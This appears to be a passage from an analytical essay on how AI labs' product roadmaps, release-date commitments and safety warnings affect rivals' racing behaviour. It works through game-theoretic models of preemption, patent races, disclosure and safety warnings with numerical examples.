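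A lab that expects one future lead to be decisive values the race above any other project. It might give up a product to concentrate on the race, but a product announcement would be unlikely to make it leave. It might slow down if it discovered that it was hopelessly far behind. That would depend on how large the leader's advantage looked rather than on what the leader planned to sell.

### A start-up, an established lab and an open-weight developer

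A start-up choosing a niche is the easiest of these to deter. It has spent little, it can choose another niche, and it has to persuade investors who have read the same announcements. Suppose five founders are considering software that reviews contracts, and a large lab announces a contract reviewer for the spring. If the product would take most of their customers, a moderate chance that it arrives may make them choose medical billing instead, even if they are unsure of the date.

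The best reason for the start-up to continue is that the lab's interest confirms the demand. Whether that outweighs the competition depends on how much of the market the lab would leave. A tool that reviews only one country's property contracts might survive alongside the lab's general tool and gain from the attention, but another general tool probably would not. The announcement is therefore likely to move the start-up to a narrower product or another industry. This has little effect on racing between frontier labs, because the start-up was never going to train a frontier model.

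An established lab with its data centres already built is much harder to deter. It has paid for the chips, and leaving them idle would save little more than the electricity. If a competitor announces a stronger coding model, the lab may stop work on its own, but it will use the computing power for something else. The lab is most vulnerable through its large customers. If they refuse to sign contracts until the competitor's model arrives, the lab may cut the price of its current model, drop a specialised version, or cancel a data centre it has not started building.

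An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Some of these developers make their money from other products, such as cloud services or chips, so they lose little if customers choose another model. Many of their users also want something a closed model cannot offer, such as the ability to modify it or run it on their own computers, so a closed lab's announcement gives them little reason to wait.

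An announcement from another open-weight developer is more threatening. People build tools and modified versions around a popular open model, which makes it more useful to everyone else who uses it. If they expect a better open model in two months, they may save their effort for that one, as Ben does in the example. A smaller open-weight developer that has not begun training might then choose a different size of model or a language that the larger developer neglects. However, Mukherjee finds cases in which these network effects discourage announcements and an established firm develops a new product only if its competitor is poor at exploiting them.

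Announcing a free model can also deter companies that charge for theirs. A start-up planning to sell access to a mid-sized model has to consider how much customers will pay once they can download a similar one. It might abandon its model and sell a service that runs the free one, which would leave fewer companies training models but just as many competing for customers.

Deterrence is therefore most plausible for expensive projects at an early stage, aimed at customers who sign long contracts or all need to use the same system. Examples include specialised models, software standards and data centres that nobody has yet ordered. Deterrence is less plausible for general research into stronger models, because the results are useful in many products and a lab can continue the research after giving up any one of them.

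Product announcements might even push labs towards that research. If customers expect A's product to become the standard, B gains little from a slightly better one, since most customers would choose A's anyway. B needs a product so much better that customers would switch regardless of what they expected others to do. B may therefore cancel a modest improvement planned for next spring and use the chips for a more ambitious model.

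## How an announcement can make a rival release sooner

A rival that stays in the market after an announcement may still change its release date, especially if the first lab to release a new kind of model wins and keeps customers.

### The preemption game

The standard model of this problem comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). As Hoppe (2002) describes it in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, two firms decide when to adopt a new technology. They have a reason to wait, because the technology gets cheaper over time, and a reason to hurry, because the first to adopt takes business from the other and gains more than the second will. Each firm sees immediately what the other has done, and neither can commit to a date.

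Suppose the best time to be first is December. If firm A plans to adopt in December, firm B does better by adopting in November and taking the lead. A expects this and plans for October, and so on. The process stops at, say, May, when the technology is still so expensive that adopting it cancels the whole advantage of being first. One firm adopts then, the other follows much later, and both earn the same overall.

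Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception when the gain from preempting a rival is small enough. Both firms may then adopt together at a later date that suits them better.

Some evidence from newspapers fits the model. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American dailies adopting offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In markets where one of two papers had left, the survivor was less likely to adopt. Fear of the other paper may have made both adopt sooner, although a paper without a competitor might also have had less need for a better press.

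### A version for AI releases

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the idea to two AI labs that start work at the same time. A model's quality rises the longer its lab works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first lab to release takes a share α of the market for good, and the other gets the rest. A lab that releases at time t earns

share of the market × e^(−rt) × quality at time t

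where r is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. Suppose quality is 1 − e^(−t), so that a model reaches 63 percent of its maximum quality after one unit of time and 86 percent after two. Let the discount rate be 0.1 and α be 0.6.

A lab with no competitor would release at 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. A lab whose competitor has already released also waits until 2.40, because it can no longer be first. Its 40 percent share is then worth 0.29.

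Being first at time 2.40 would be worth 0.43, so each lab wants to release just before the other. Being first is still better than following at time 1.5, when it is worth 0.40, and at time 1, when it is worth 0.34. Its value falls to 0.29, the same as following, at about time 0.72. The first release therefore comes at 0.72, when the model has reached about half its maximum quality. If a unit of time is six months, the lab releases after a little over four months instead of fourteen.

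The result is very sensitive to the first lab's advantage:

| First lab's share (α) | First release | Quality of that model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 51% | 1.67 | 81% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 51% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32% |

Even a 51 percent share brings the first release forward by almost a third, from 2.40 to 1.67. Profits change little near the best date, so a lab loses only about 4 percent of the market's value by releasing that early, and a small advantage is enough to make it worthwhile.

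Qi states that both labs release at the same moment and cites a cluster of four frontier releases in November 2025 as support. But the formula for that moment, 0.72, assumes that the second lab waits until 2.40. If both labs released at 0.72 and split the market, each would earn 0.24, less than the 0.29 it could earn by letting the other go first. The payoffs therefore imply one early release and one late one, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's game, so a cluster of releases is weaker evidence for the model than Qi suggests.

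The model also equates quality with safety, so within it more development always makes a release less harmful. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was so capable, which suggests that safety can fall as quality rises.

### A date that binds one lab

Qi does not consider the case where only one lab commits to a date, so the figures below are a new calculation from the same payoffs, with α at 0.6. Lab A must release exactly on its announced date, while Lab B can release at any time.

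| A's date | B earns by releasing just before A | B earns by waiting until 2.40 | B's choice | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | Waits | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.29 | Releases first | 0.23 |
| 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Releases first | 0.28 |
| 2.4 | 0.43 | 0.29 | Releases first | 0.29 |

B has a reason to release before the announced date only if that date is later than 0.72, when the first release would have come without an announcement. To beat a date of 0.5, B would have to release a model at less than 40 percent of its maximum quality, and it would rather release a good model second.

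A's binding commitment to a late release date can speed up or delay B's release, depending on what B previously expected. If B thought it had no competitor, it was planning to release at 2.40, and learning that A is committed to 2.0 makes it release slightly sooner. If B already feared that A might release at any moment, one of them would have released at 0.72 without the commitment. The commitment lets B wait until almost 2.0, so the first model to reach customers is much better.

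Committing to 2.0 lowers A's payoff only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28, because racing would use up the leader's advantage. Hoppe argues more generally that preemption can leave both firms worse off than if one could credibly promise not to preempt the other.

If both labs were bound to 2.40, they would earn 0.36 each. But once A has promised, B can earn 0.43 by staying free, so it has no reason to make the same promise. Qi finds that credible commitments can hold both labs to a later date. With these payoffs, the two promises would have to be linked, for example by a clause that releases A from its promise if B refuses to match it.

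### How much a one-day lead is worth

The undercutting in this example depends on the extreme assumption in Qi's model that a lab gets 60 percent of the market permanently whether it releases one day or one year before its competitor.

In Reinganum's 1981 model, which Fudenberg and Tirole built on, the first firm to adopt earns higher profits only until the other adopts. Hoppe explains that the firms must fix their dates in advance. One chooses an early date and the other a later one, and the later firm has no wish to undercut the earlier one. If firm A is certain to adopt on 1 December, firm B gains only a one-day lead by adopting on 30 November. In Fudenberg and Tirole's version, preemption is attractive because A can change its plans. Once B has adopted, A waits until the date that suits it best as a follower, which gives B a long lead.

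With profits of this kind, a binding date protects the lab that announces it. Which version fits AI better probably depends on the customer. On OpenRouter, where developers can switch easily, a one-day lead should be worth little. Releasing first could matter much more if a large company is about to choose a supplier for three years and will take the first model that meets its requirements.

### Dates that do not fully bind

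Most commitments to a release date only rule out releasing late. A contract that penalises A for delivering after 2.0 still lets A release at 1.0. B still has to fear an early release, so the first model still comes out at about 0.72. To slow the race, A would have to promise not to release before 2.0, which customers rarely ask for.

If A can break its announced date without penalty, Qi finds that both labs ignore the date. If A announced 2.0, B would want to release before then. A knows this and would rather release before B does, so the first release returns to 0.72.

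Announcing a false early date does not help A either. Suppose A announces a release date of 0.5, hoping that B will stop racing and give it time to release a better model. When 0.5 passes without a release, B knows that A was bluffing and can still release by 0.72. The bluff works only if B has already moved its staff and chips to another project and cannot quickly move them back.

These results assume that each lab knows how good the other's model is. But B may only learn from an announcement that A is working on the same thing. In that case, B would have planned to release at 2.40 before the announcement, and a vague statement that A has a similar model could bring the first release forward to 0.72. A binding date of 2.0 would bring it forward much less, because B would know how long it could safely wait.

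Hoppe reports that uncertainty about a rival's ability to innovate tends to slow the first adoption in Fudenberg and Tirole's game, because a firm that thinks its rival may be able only to follow has less reason to rush. This might suggest that labs should keep their work secret.

Firms can fear preemption even when they keep their progress secret. In the model in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), firms cannot see each other's breakthroughs. After a breakthrough, a firm can keep improving its invention or patent it, which ends the race. Some firms patent too early because a competitor might be about to do the same, and this fear grows with the number of competitors. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and estimated that the best research time for society was 43 percent longer than the time firms took.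 The patented inventions had only 62 percent of the social value they could have had. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers could not observe how quickly a seed improves with research and had to choose values that matched the industry's research times and returns.

Frontier labs already assume that their competitors are working on stronger models, so a roadmap will probably calm them more often than it hurries them. A lab with a new kind of product that nobody expects has more reason to worry that announcing it will provoke rivals.

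### A compulsory wait after the announcement

Qi argues that it would backfire if a regulator tried to slow the race by making labs wait between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. The lab that announced first would also release first, so labs would race to announce. If a lab could not change its model during the wait, the model's quality would depend on how early the lab announced it.

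With a compulsory wait of 0.3, Qi's formula predicts that the first lab will announce at 0.42 and release at 0.72. Customers get the model no sooner or later than they would without the wait, but at 34 percent of its maximum quality instead of 51 percent.

Qi's own payoffs do not support this conclusion. The wait postpones the leader's and the follower's profits equally and reduces both by about 3 percent, so leading and following are still equally attractive at 0.72. The first lab would announce at 0.72 and release the same model at 1.02. The race does move to the announcement, and the public waits longer, but the model's quality does not change.

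The argument also depends on the freeze. Qi compares it to drug approval, in which a company may not reformulate a drug while the regulator reviews it. If labs could keep improving their models, Qi expects the first release to come at 1.02 with a better model, at 64 percent of its maximum quality in this example. That assumes labs announce completion honestly. A lab could declare an unfinished model complete at 0.42, keep working on it, and release it at 0.72, as it would without the rule. Proposals for waiting periods therefore need to define what counts as finished and what a lab may change afterwards.

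### Letting the rival go first

In all these models except Reinganum's, a lab wants to be slightly ahead of its competitor. But a lab may prefer to be behind if releasing first is risky and it can learn from the other lab's release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two labs that can each release an AI system in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second. If a released system proves unsafe, its developer pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A release shows everyone whether that system is safe. It also gives the other lab evidence about its own system, because the two may share faults.

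The table applies their formulas to three cases. A lab with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe model and loses 9 from an unsafe one. The two labs' models are either both safe or both unsafe. If only one lab releases in the first period, it keeps most of the market after the other releases.

| Case | Both release now | One releases, the other waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% risk, perfect tests, first lab keeps 80% | 0.34 each | 0.50 and 0.18 | 0.44 each |
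| 14% risk, perfect tests, first lab keeps 80% | 0.23 each | 0.29 and 0.17 | 0.43 each |
| 12% risk, tests find 75% of unsafe models, first lab keeps 55% | 0.34 each | 0.28 and 0.40 | 0.20 each |

At 12 percent risk with perfect tests, B should release now whatever A does. Releasing earns B 0.34 instead of 0.18 if A releases, and 0.50 instead of 0.44 if A waits, so nothing A announces about its own release date changes B's decision. Both labs release, although each would have earned more if both had waited.

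When the risk rises to 14 percent, B's best choice is to copy A. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call the bad outcome a race driven by fear of missing out, in which each lab releases only because it expects the other to. An announcement could matter a great deal, even if it is cheap talk. If A says it will wait and B believes it, A earns 0.43 by keeping its word and 0.29 by breaking it. B may still doubt A, because a lab secretly planning to release would also want its competitor to wait. But a rumour that A is about to release could start a race that neither lab wants.

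This case depends partly on how the model divides liability. Releasing is less risky for B when A also releases, because each lab then has half the customers and pays half the cost of an unsafe AI system. A lab that had to pay in full for a disaster caused by its own system would have less reason to follow A.

In the last case, tests miss a quarter of unsafe models and being first brings little advantage. B now wants to do the opposite of A. If A releases, B earns more than A by waiting to see whether A's model causes harm. So if A announces that it will release soon, B delays its own release. Each lab would like to commit to a late date so that the other takes the risk, which reverses the usual incentive to announce early.

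Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that a harmful race is more likely when the first lab has a larger advantage and when the labs' technologies are more alike. If one lab's model is safe, a similar model tends to be safe too, so each lab expects to face a competitor later and values its head start more. But similarity makes a competitor's release more informative, which can lead the labs to wait when their own tests are poor.

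Evidence from other industries gives some support to waiting to learn. Hoppe cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, which included failed pioneers that earlier studies had left out. Almost half the pioneers did not survive, and later entrants were more successful on average. For AI, the lesson would apply best to faults that appear quickly and can be fixed by withdrawing the model. A lab learns little from a competitor's release if the harm takes years to appear, and a developer that has published its model's weights cannot take them back.

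### Preempting with a price cut

A rival can get ahead of an announced product by cutting prices, without bringing its own release forward. *Announcement, Entry, and Preemption When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (Gerlach, 2004) studies a new firm entering a market in which customers find it expensive to change suppliers. Announcing early persuades some customers to wait, but the established firm also learns that competition is coming and can cut its prices to win those customers before the product arrives.

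Suppose a bank is about to sign a three-year contract with Lab B when Lab A announces a better model for the autumn. The bank decides to wait, so B offers it a third off for signing this week. B might make the same offer to other banks whose contracts do not end until the autumn. If A had said nothing, A would have lost the first bank, but B would have had no reason to pursue the others. Whether A should announce depends on how many customers are about to commit and how cheaply B can win the rest.

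Gerlach finds that entrants sometimes announce and sometimes stay silent, and that this behaviour is best for firms and customers taken together, though customers alone might be better off if the law banned announcements. When nobody can verify entrants' claims, some announce vaporware. This can help customers, possibly because an established firm cuts its prices to compete with a product that is never released.

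A price cut is less worrying for safety than an early release, because B can offer the bank a discount on a model B has already tested. But the discount could leave B with less money for its next model, or make it more anxious to release that model before the contracts come up for renewal.

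## What news of a lead does to a rival's effort

Announcing a release date usually reveals some progress. A lab that promises a model in six weeks has probably finished training it, so a competitor still months from that point learns that it is behind. The news might make the competitor give up or work harder, depending largely on whether the lead is contestable, meaning that the competitor can still overturn it by trying harder.

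Suppose Labs A and B both want a contract worth $100 million, and B can speed up its work by spending an extra $20 million.

| What B learns about A | B's chance at its planned pace | B's chance if it hurries | Value of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is level with B | 50% | 65% | $15 million |
| A is two months ahead | 20% | 50% | $30 million |
| A is a year ahead | 2% | 5% | $3 million |

B should hurry only if A is two months ahead. If B had thought the labs were level, news of a two-month lead would make it speed up, while news of a one-year lead might make it drop the project. The percentages are invented. Economic models of research races differ on whether being slightly behind makes a firm try harder.

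### A race with two breakthroughs

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, modelled two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm's effort, e, is the rate at which it makes breakthroughs. Effort costs ½αe² per unit of time, where α measures how expensive research is. At any moment the firm's best effort is

e = (what the race will be worth to it after its next breakthrough − what the race is worth to it now) / α

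The table shows the model's solution for firms that can see each other's progress, with a patent worth 1, α equal to 1 and a discount rate of 0.2.

| Firm's own position | Effort if rival has no breakthrough | Effort if rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| One breakthrough | 0.53 | 0.72 |

A firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by 29 percent when its rival makes one, because its own first breakthrough would now only bring it level, a position worth 0.28, instead of putting it in the lead, which is worth 0.47. A firm with one breakthrough works 36 percent harder when its rival catches up, because it may now lose a patent it was likely to win.

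Firms usually can't see each other's progress, but they can guess at it. In Kocourek's model, a firm that hasn't made a breakthrough gradually slows down, growing more pessimistic as its rival has had more time to make one. A firm that has made a breakthrough speeds up for the same reason.

Kocourek then lets firms prove a breakthrough without giving away the method, for example by publishing a video of a working prototype. The announcement discourages a rival that has no breakthrough. But the rival may already have one, or make one later, and it will then work harder than if it had thought it was ahead. It will also know more about the announcer than the announcer knows about it. A firm never reveals a breakthrough once its rival has revealed one, because the rival is already a step from the patent and would only work harder.

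If neither firm has revealed anything, whether a successful firm reveals its breakthrough depends on how costly research is. Kocourek measures this by what a firm with no competitor would expect to earn, after allowing for research costs and delay, as a share of the patent's value. Below 26.3 percent, the firm reveals at once, because its rival will probably stay behind, and discouraged, for a long time. Above 34.8 percent, it never reveals, because its rival will soon catch up. Between those figures, firms sometimes reveal early in the race and later stop. In the example, the share is 23 percent, so the firm reveals its breakthrough.

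In Kocourek's model, a leader has more reason to keep quiet about its progress when rivals can catch up quickly. AI labs usually overtake one another within months, yet they often publicise their progress. They may have reasons that the model leaves out, such as raising money. The model also leaves out the risk that an announcement shows rivals a problem is solvable, even if it gives no hint of the method. That risk could be large in AI.

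In this model, a firm with no breakthrough always slows down when it learns that its rival has one, unlike Lab B when it is two months behind. One reason is that the trailing firm in Kocourek's model has to make both breakthroughs from scratch, while an AI lab that is behind can study the leader's product and use published methods. Extra effort may therefore help the lab more than it would help the firm. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, expected drug developers to either speed up or slow down after a competitor's interim success, depending on how strong the competitor was.

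### Why a large prize encourages secrecy

News of a lead can also change what a rival works on. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can build a product with an old method or look for a new, better one. Suppose building with the old method takes 26 months on average, discovering the new one takes 12, and building with it takes another 6. Both firms start by looking for the new method, and one of them, firm A, finds it.

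Once B learns of A's discovery, it has a 19 percent chance of winning if it immediately starts building with the old method and a 17 percent chance if it keeps looking for the new one. B therefore stops its research and builds with the old method, which Kim and Poggi call a fall-back strategy. An AI lab might do something similar if it heard that a competitor had found a better way to train models. It would bring forward a release based on its existing method, racing to launch while doing less research.

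Suppose the race costs each firm $1 million a month, and the law lets A keep using a secret method even if B later discovers and patents it. If A keeps its discovery secret, B continues its research, and A's chance of winning is 83 percent instead of 81. Or A can patent the method and license it to B for a fee.

| Prize | A's expected profit if it licenses | A's expected profit if it keeps the secret |
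|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $80.1 million | $78.3 million |
| $400 million | $323.9 million | $328.3 million |

Licensing ends the race sooner, which saves the same running costs whatever the size of the prize, but the extra two percentage points A gets from secrecy are worth more when the prize is larger. In this example, secrecy becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds $186 million. If the law protected secret users less than 80 percent of the time, A would license the method however large the prize.

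A lab that does not license its training methods has even less reason to reveal them, since it would receive no fee. A lab that expects one future lead to be decisive is competing for an enormous prize, so it might publish release dates but leave out the research progress that would most change its rivals' plans.

Kim and Poggi regard secrecy as harmful because it makes B waste time looking for something A already has. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome that waste.

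### When disclosure makes no difference

A lab can also reveal that it has failed, for example by cancelling a project that rivals are pursuing too. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti found that how much of this news firms disclose does not affect total welfare if the firms are alike and the first to invest takes the whole market.

The paper's 2021 version, *Negative results in science*, explains why. Suppose two firms are considering the same project, which has a 50 percent chance of being sound. Launching it costs $60 million. The first firm to launch earns $100 million if the project is sound and nothing if it is flawed, and the other firm gets nothing. Both firms test before launching. If the project is flawed, each firm's tests find the flaw at a rate of 10 percent a month, and a firm that finds it quits.

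If firms publish their failures, a month without bad news is as informative as two months of one firm's tests. After about two months, both firms are 60 percent confident, which is just enough for a launch to break even. Neither waits longer, because the other would launch first. If failures are private, a firm has only its own tests and takes about four months to become 60 percent confident. It also has to worry that a rival that hasn't launched may have held off because it found a flaw.

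Publishing failures therefore makes firms launch sooner but does not raise their expected profit, which is zero either way because the competition to be first cancels the benefit of the extra information. A regulator who is more concerned about failed launches than the firms are would prefer the results to stay private, so that the firms wait longer.

This result depends on the loser getting nothing, so it doesn't necessarily count against publishing failed safety tests. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that publishing failures is more likely to be beneficial when the firm that comes second also earns a good return, as it generally does in AI. They advise governments to make competition less winner-takes-all before regulating disclosure. The later version adds that rules pushing every firm to disclose more can backfire, especially when competition is severe.

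### A safety warning that hints at a lead

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, by Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China, models a lab that wants to announce a danger without announcing its progress. Lab A has verified evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence helps defenders protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests to Lab B that A may be ahead. B then decides whether to make its next research investment on schedule or bring it forward.

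Suppose 60 percent of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, meaning they have reached a milestone that gives them a valuable but contestable lead. Hurrying adds 10 to B's payoff if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, it subtracts 4, which includes the extra risk of an accident now that the danger is confirmed. B therefore expects to gain from hurrying if it thinks A is more than 40 percent likely to be advanced.

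If B hurries, A loses 2 when A is advanced and 1 when it is not. A receives 1.4 for publishing a warning. Part of this is its own benefit from the defenders' work, and the rest may be a subsidy or good publicity. Only A knows the cost of preparing the warning, for example of having the evidence checked independently, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 5.

If B never responded to warnings, advanced labs and other labs would be equally willing to publish them. Sixty percent of warnings would then come from advanced labs, and B would want to hurry. If B always responded, an advanced lab would lose more than the reward and would never warn anyone. Every warning would come from a lab that was not advanced, so B would have no reason to hurry. The only stable result is for B to hurry some of the time, with a probability of

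x = b / [K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)]

Here b is the reward, K_H and K_L are A's losses of 2 and 1, q is the share of labs that are advanced (60 percent), and u is B's threshold of 40 percent. The expression in square brackets equals 2.8, so a reward of 1.4 gives a probability of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the reward rises to 2.1.

| For every 1,000 dangerous findings | Reward of 1.4 | Reward of 2.1 |
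|---|---|---|
| Warnings from advanced labs | 48 | 72 |
| Warnings from other labs | 72 | 108 |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that B hurries after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Times B hurries | 60 | 135 |

The larger reward produces 50 percent more warnings, but B hurries more than twice as often. B's belief about who publishes warnings does not change. The larger reward would attract more advanced labs if B's behaviour stayed the same, but B's extra hurrying deters just enough of them to keep their share at 40 percent. A regulator who checked only the number and quality of warnings would think the subsidy was working and miss the extra racing.

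The exact 40 percent depends on all rivals having the same costs. If their costs differ, Ding finds that a larger reward slightly raises the proportion of warnings that come from advanced labs, but still increases both the number of warnings and the chance that a rival hurries.

Whether the warnings make people safer depends on how much the defenders achieve. In Ding's illustration, their work cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that hurries raises it by 4. With those figures, a reward of 1.4 prevents 1.2 accidents for every 1,000 dangerous findings. The benefit disappears at 2.1, and any larger reward makes accidents more likely. The safest reward is 1.05, which produces only 90 warnings.

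Compulsory public reporting would be worse in this example. B would know that 60 percent of reports came from advanced labs and would rush after every report, causing ten more accidents than no reporting would.

Voluntary warnings that earn no outside reward always reduce the risk in the model, because a lab publishes one only if it gains more from the defenders' work than it loses from a rival's response, including its share of the extra accident risk. That reasoning fails if the warning protects mainly the lab's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people. Unrewarded warnings may also be rare. If the total reward is 1 or less, a second outcome is possible in which fear of pursuit keeps every lab silent, although Ding considers it less plausible.

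Real warnings can reveal more than the warning in the model. Anthropic published a summary of benchmark results with its warning about Claude Mythos Preview, so competitors did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone.

### Warnings that rivals do not see

A lab could instead report the danger to defenders in confidence. If every report were confidential and none leaked, B would never learn of a warning and would keep to its schedule. But a confidential report may reach fewer defenders, so Ding also considers labs that can choose between confidential and public warnings.

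Suppose a public warning still earns 1.4 and a confidential one earns 1.2 because it protects fewer people. An advanced lab gains 0.2 by reporting publicly but loses 2 if B hurries, so it is indifferent between the two kinds of warning when the chance of B hurrying is 10 percent. If the chance were higher, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and B would have no reason to respond to public warnings. If it were lower, they would all report publicly, and B would hurry every time. The chance therefore settles at 10 percent. Labs that are not advanced lose less from a response, so they all report publicly.

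| For every 1,000 dangerous findings | Public warnings only | Confidential option added |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | 120 | 173 |
| Confidential reports | 0 | 75 |
| Times B hurries | 60 | 17 |
| Accidents prevented | 1.2 | 6.0 |

In the last row, a confidential report is assumed to cut the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, and 40 percent of public warnings still come from advanced labs. The improvement comes from B hurrying less often, which also encourages more labs to report.

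The confidential option also solves the subsidy problem. If both rewards rise by 0.7, they still differ by 0.2, so B still hurries after only 10 percent of public warnings. Labs then make 388 reports and B hurries 27 times, compared with 135 times when labs can only report publicly.

All this depends on B not finding out about the confidential reports. Leaks from frontier labs are common, and a report sent to dozens of software companies would be hard to keep secret. A rival that heard a rumour of such a report might treat it as stronger evidence of a lead than a public warning, since in the model only advanced labs report confidentially.

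### When the lead is out of reach

Ding's results depend on the assumption that hurrying is worth more to B when A is ahead. In a footnote, Ding explains that if the lead is insurmountable, hurrying is instead worth less to B when A is advanced. Evidence of A's progress would then discourage B from hurrying. Advanced labs would want to be recognised as advanced, and would have more reason than other labs to publish warnings.

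Some evidence suggests that a small lead in AI can discourage rivals. In simulations by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, a firm less than four months behind invests almost nothing. But the leading labs have repeatedly fallen that far behind and kept investing. They may expect the next model to give them another chance, or believe that the final prize is too large to abandon. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* cites a report by OpenAI that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

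News of a competitor's lead seems more likely to speed up work at the few frontier labs than to stop it. A smaller developer that is a year behind and short of chips is more likely to give up. A published roadmap could therefore reduce the number of labs in the race while making the remaining ones go faster.

A lab that thinks the first company to automate AI research will win permanently has reason to try hardest just before a rival succeeds, and little reason to try afterwards. Such a lab would respond most strongly to evidence that a rival was close.

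### Volunteers who fall behind

These models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired online volunteers to play a game much like the one in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In each round, unsafe development moved a company forward one and a half steps instead of one and also earned more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

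The player who had gone further won a £2 bonus, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who had always chosen unsafe development, and half that for someone who had chosen it half the time.

The main analysis excludes the first round and covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. Volunteers chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no detectable difference. They added the 10 percent group after early results did not match their predictions. People who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose unsafe development.

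The findings about rivals come from unplanned analyses. Among people who had just chosen safely, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 percent. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development to about 65 percent. In the planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

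The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 percent, or from 50 percent of the time to 57. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate was reversed, and players who were ahead chose unsafe development more often. Averaged over all situations, there was no clear sign that falling behind made people less careful.

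The volunteers are also a poor substitute for AI labs. They decided alone, within two minutes, for a few pounds. A lab's decision to shorten safety tests involves managers, investors and staff who may object, and an accident could harm people outside the company. In the game, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind had little to lose by taking risks, whereas a lab in second place can still cause a disaster.

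The experiment's most important limitation for roadmaps is that it can't show whether people would have behaved more safely if the rival's choices, earnings, risk and progress had been hidden, because every player could see them after each round. The players' response to a rival's conduct is probably more likely to apply to labs than their response to falling behind, since people often copy each other's last move in repeated games. If it does, a roadmap that reveals shorter safety testing could provoke rivals more than one that reveals a lead.

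## When openness reassures rivals who share a danger

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the remarks as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

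In most of the earlier models, each lab competes for a private prize and bears mainly its own risks. If a disaster would hurt every lab, each may prefer to slow down as long as the others do, and could be reassured by seeing that they have. In Gan's calibration, the run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months when three labs race, but 69 months when they follow a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research.

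Openness can help only at intermediate levels of danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing country that can each race or pause. If catastrophe is likely enough, both pause without reassurance. If each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe, both race. In between, both would prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone, so evidence about the other country could change the outcome.

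### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the risk

In one of the first formal models of an AI race, information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

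A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

With n teams, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of

x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety is instead its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. The table applies these rules to two teams with an enmity of 1.

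| Capabilities | Risk of disaster if each team knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |

A team has no need to cut precautions when it can see that it is far ahead, but it cuts almost all of them when it can see a rival just behind, because otherwise the rival would overtake it by cutting its own.

If µ is 2, the average risk is 33 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. The risk is zero when teams do not know even their own capabilities, because each then has an even chance of winning and little reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers in 2013 were close to that position. Labs that can test their models have some knowledge of their own capabilities, so their practical choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

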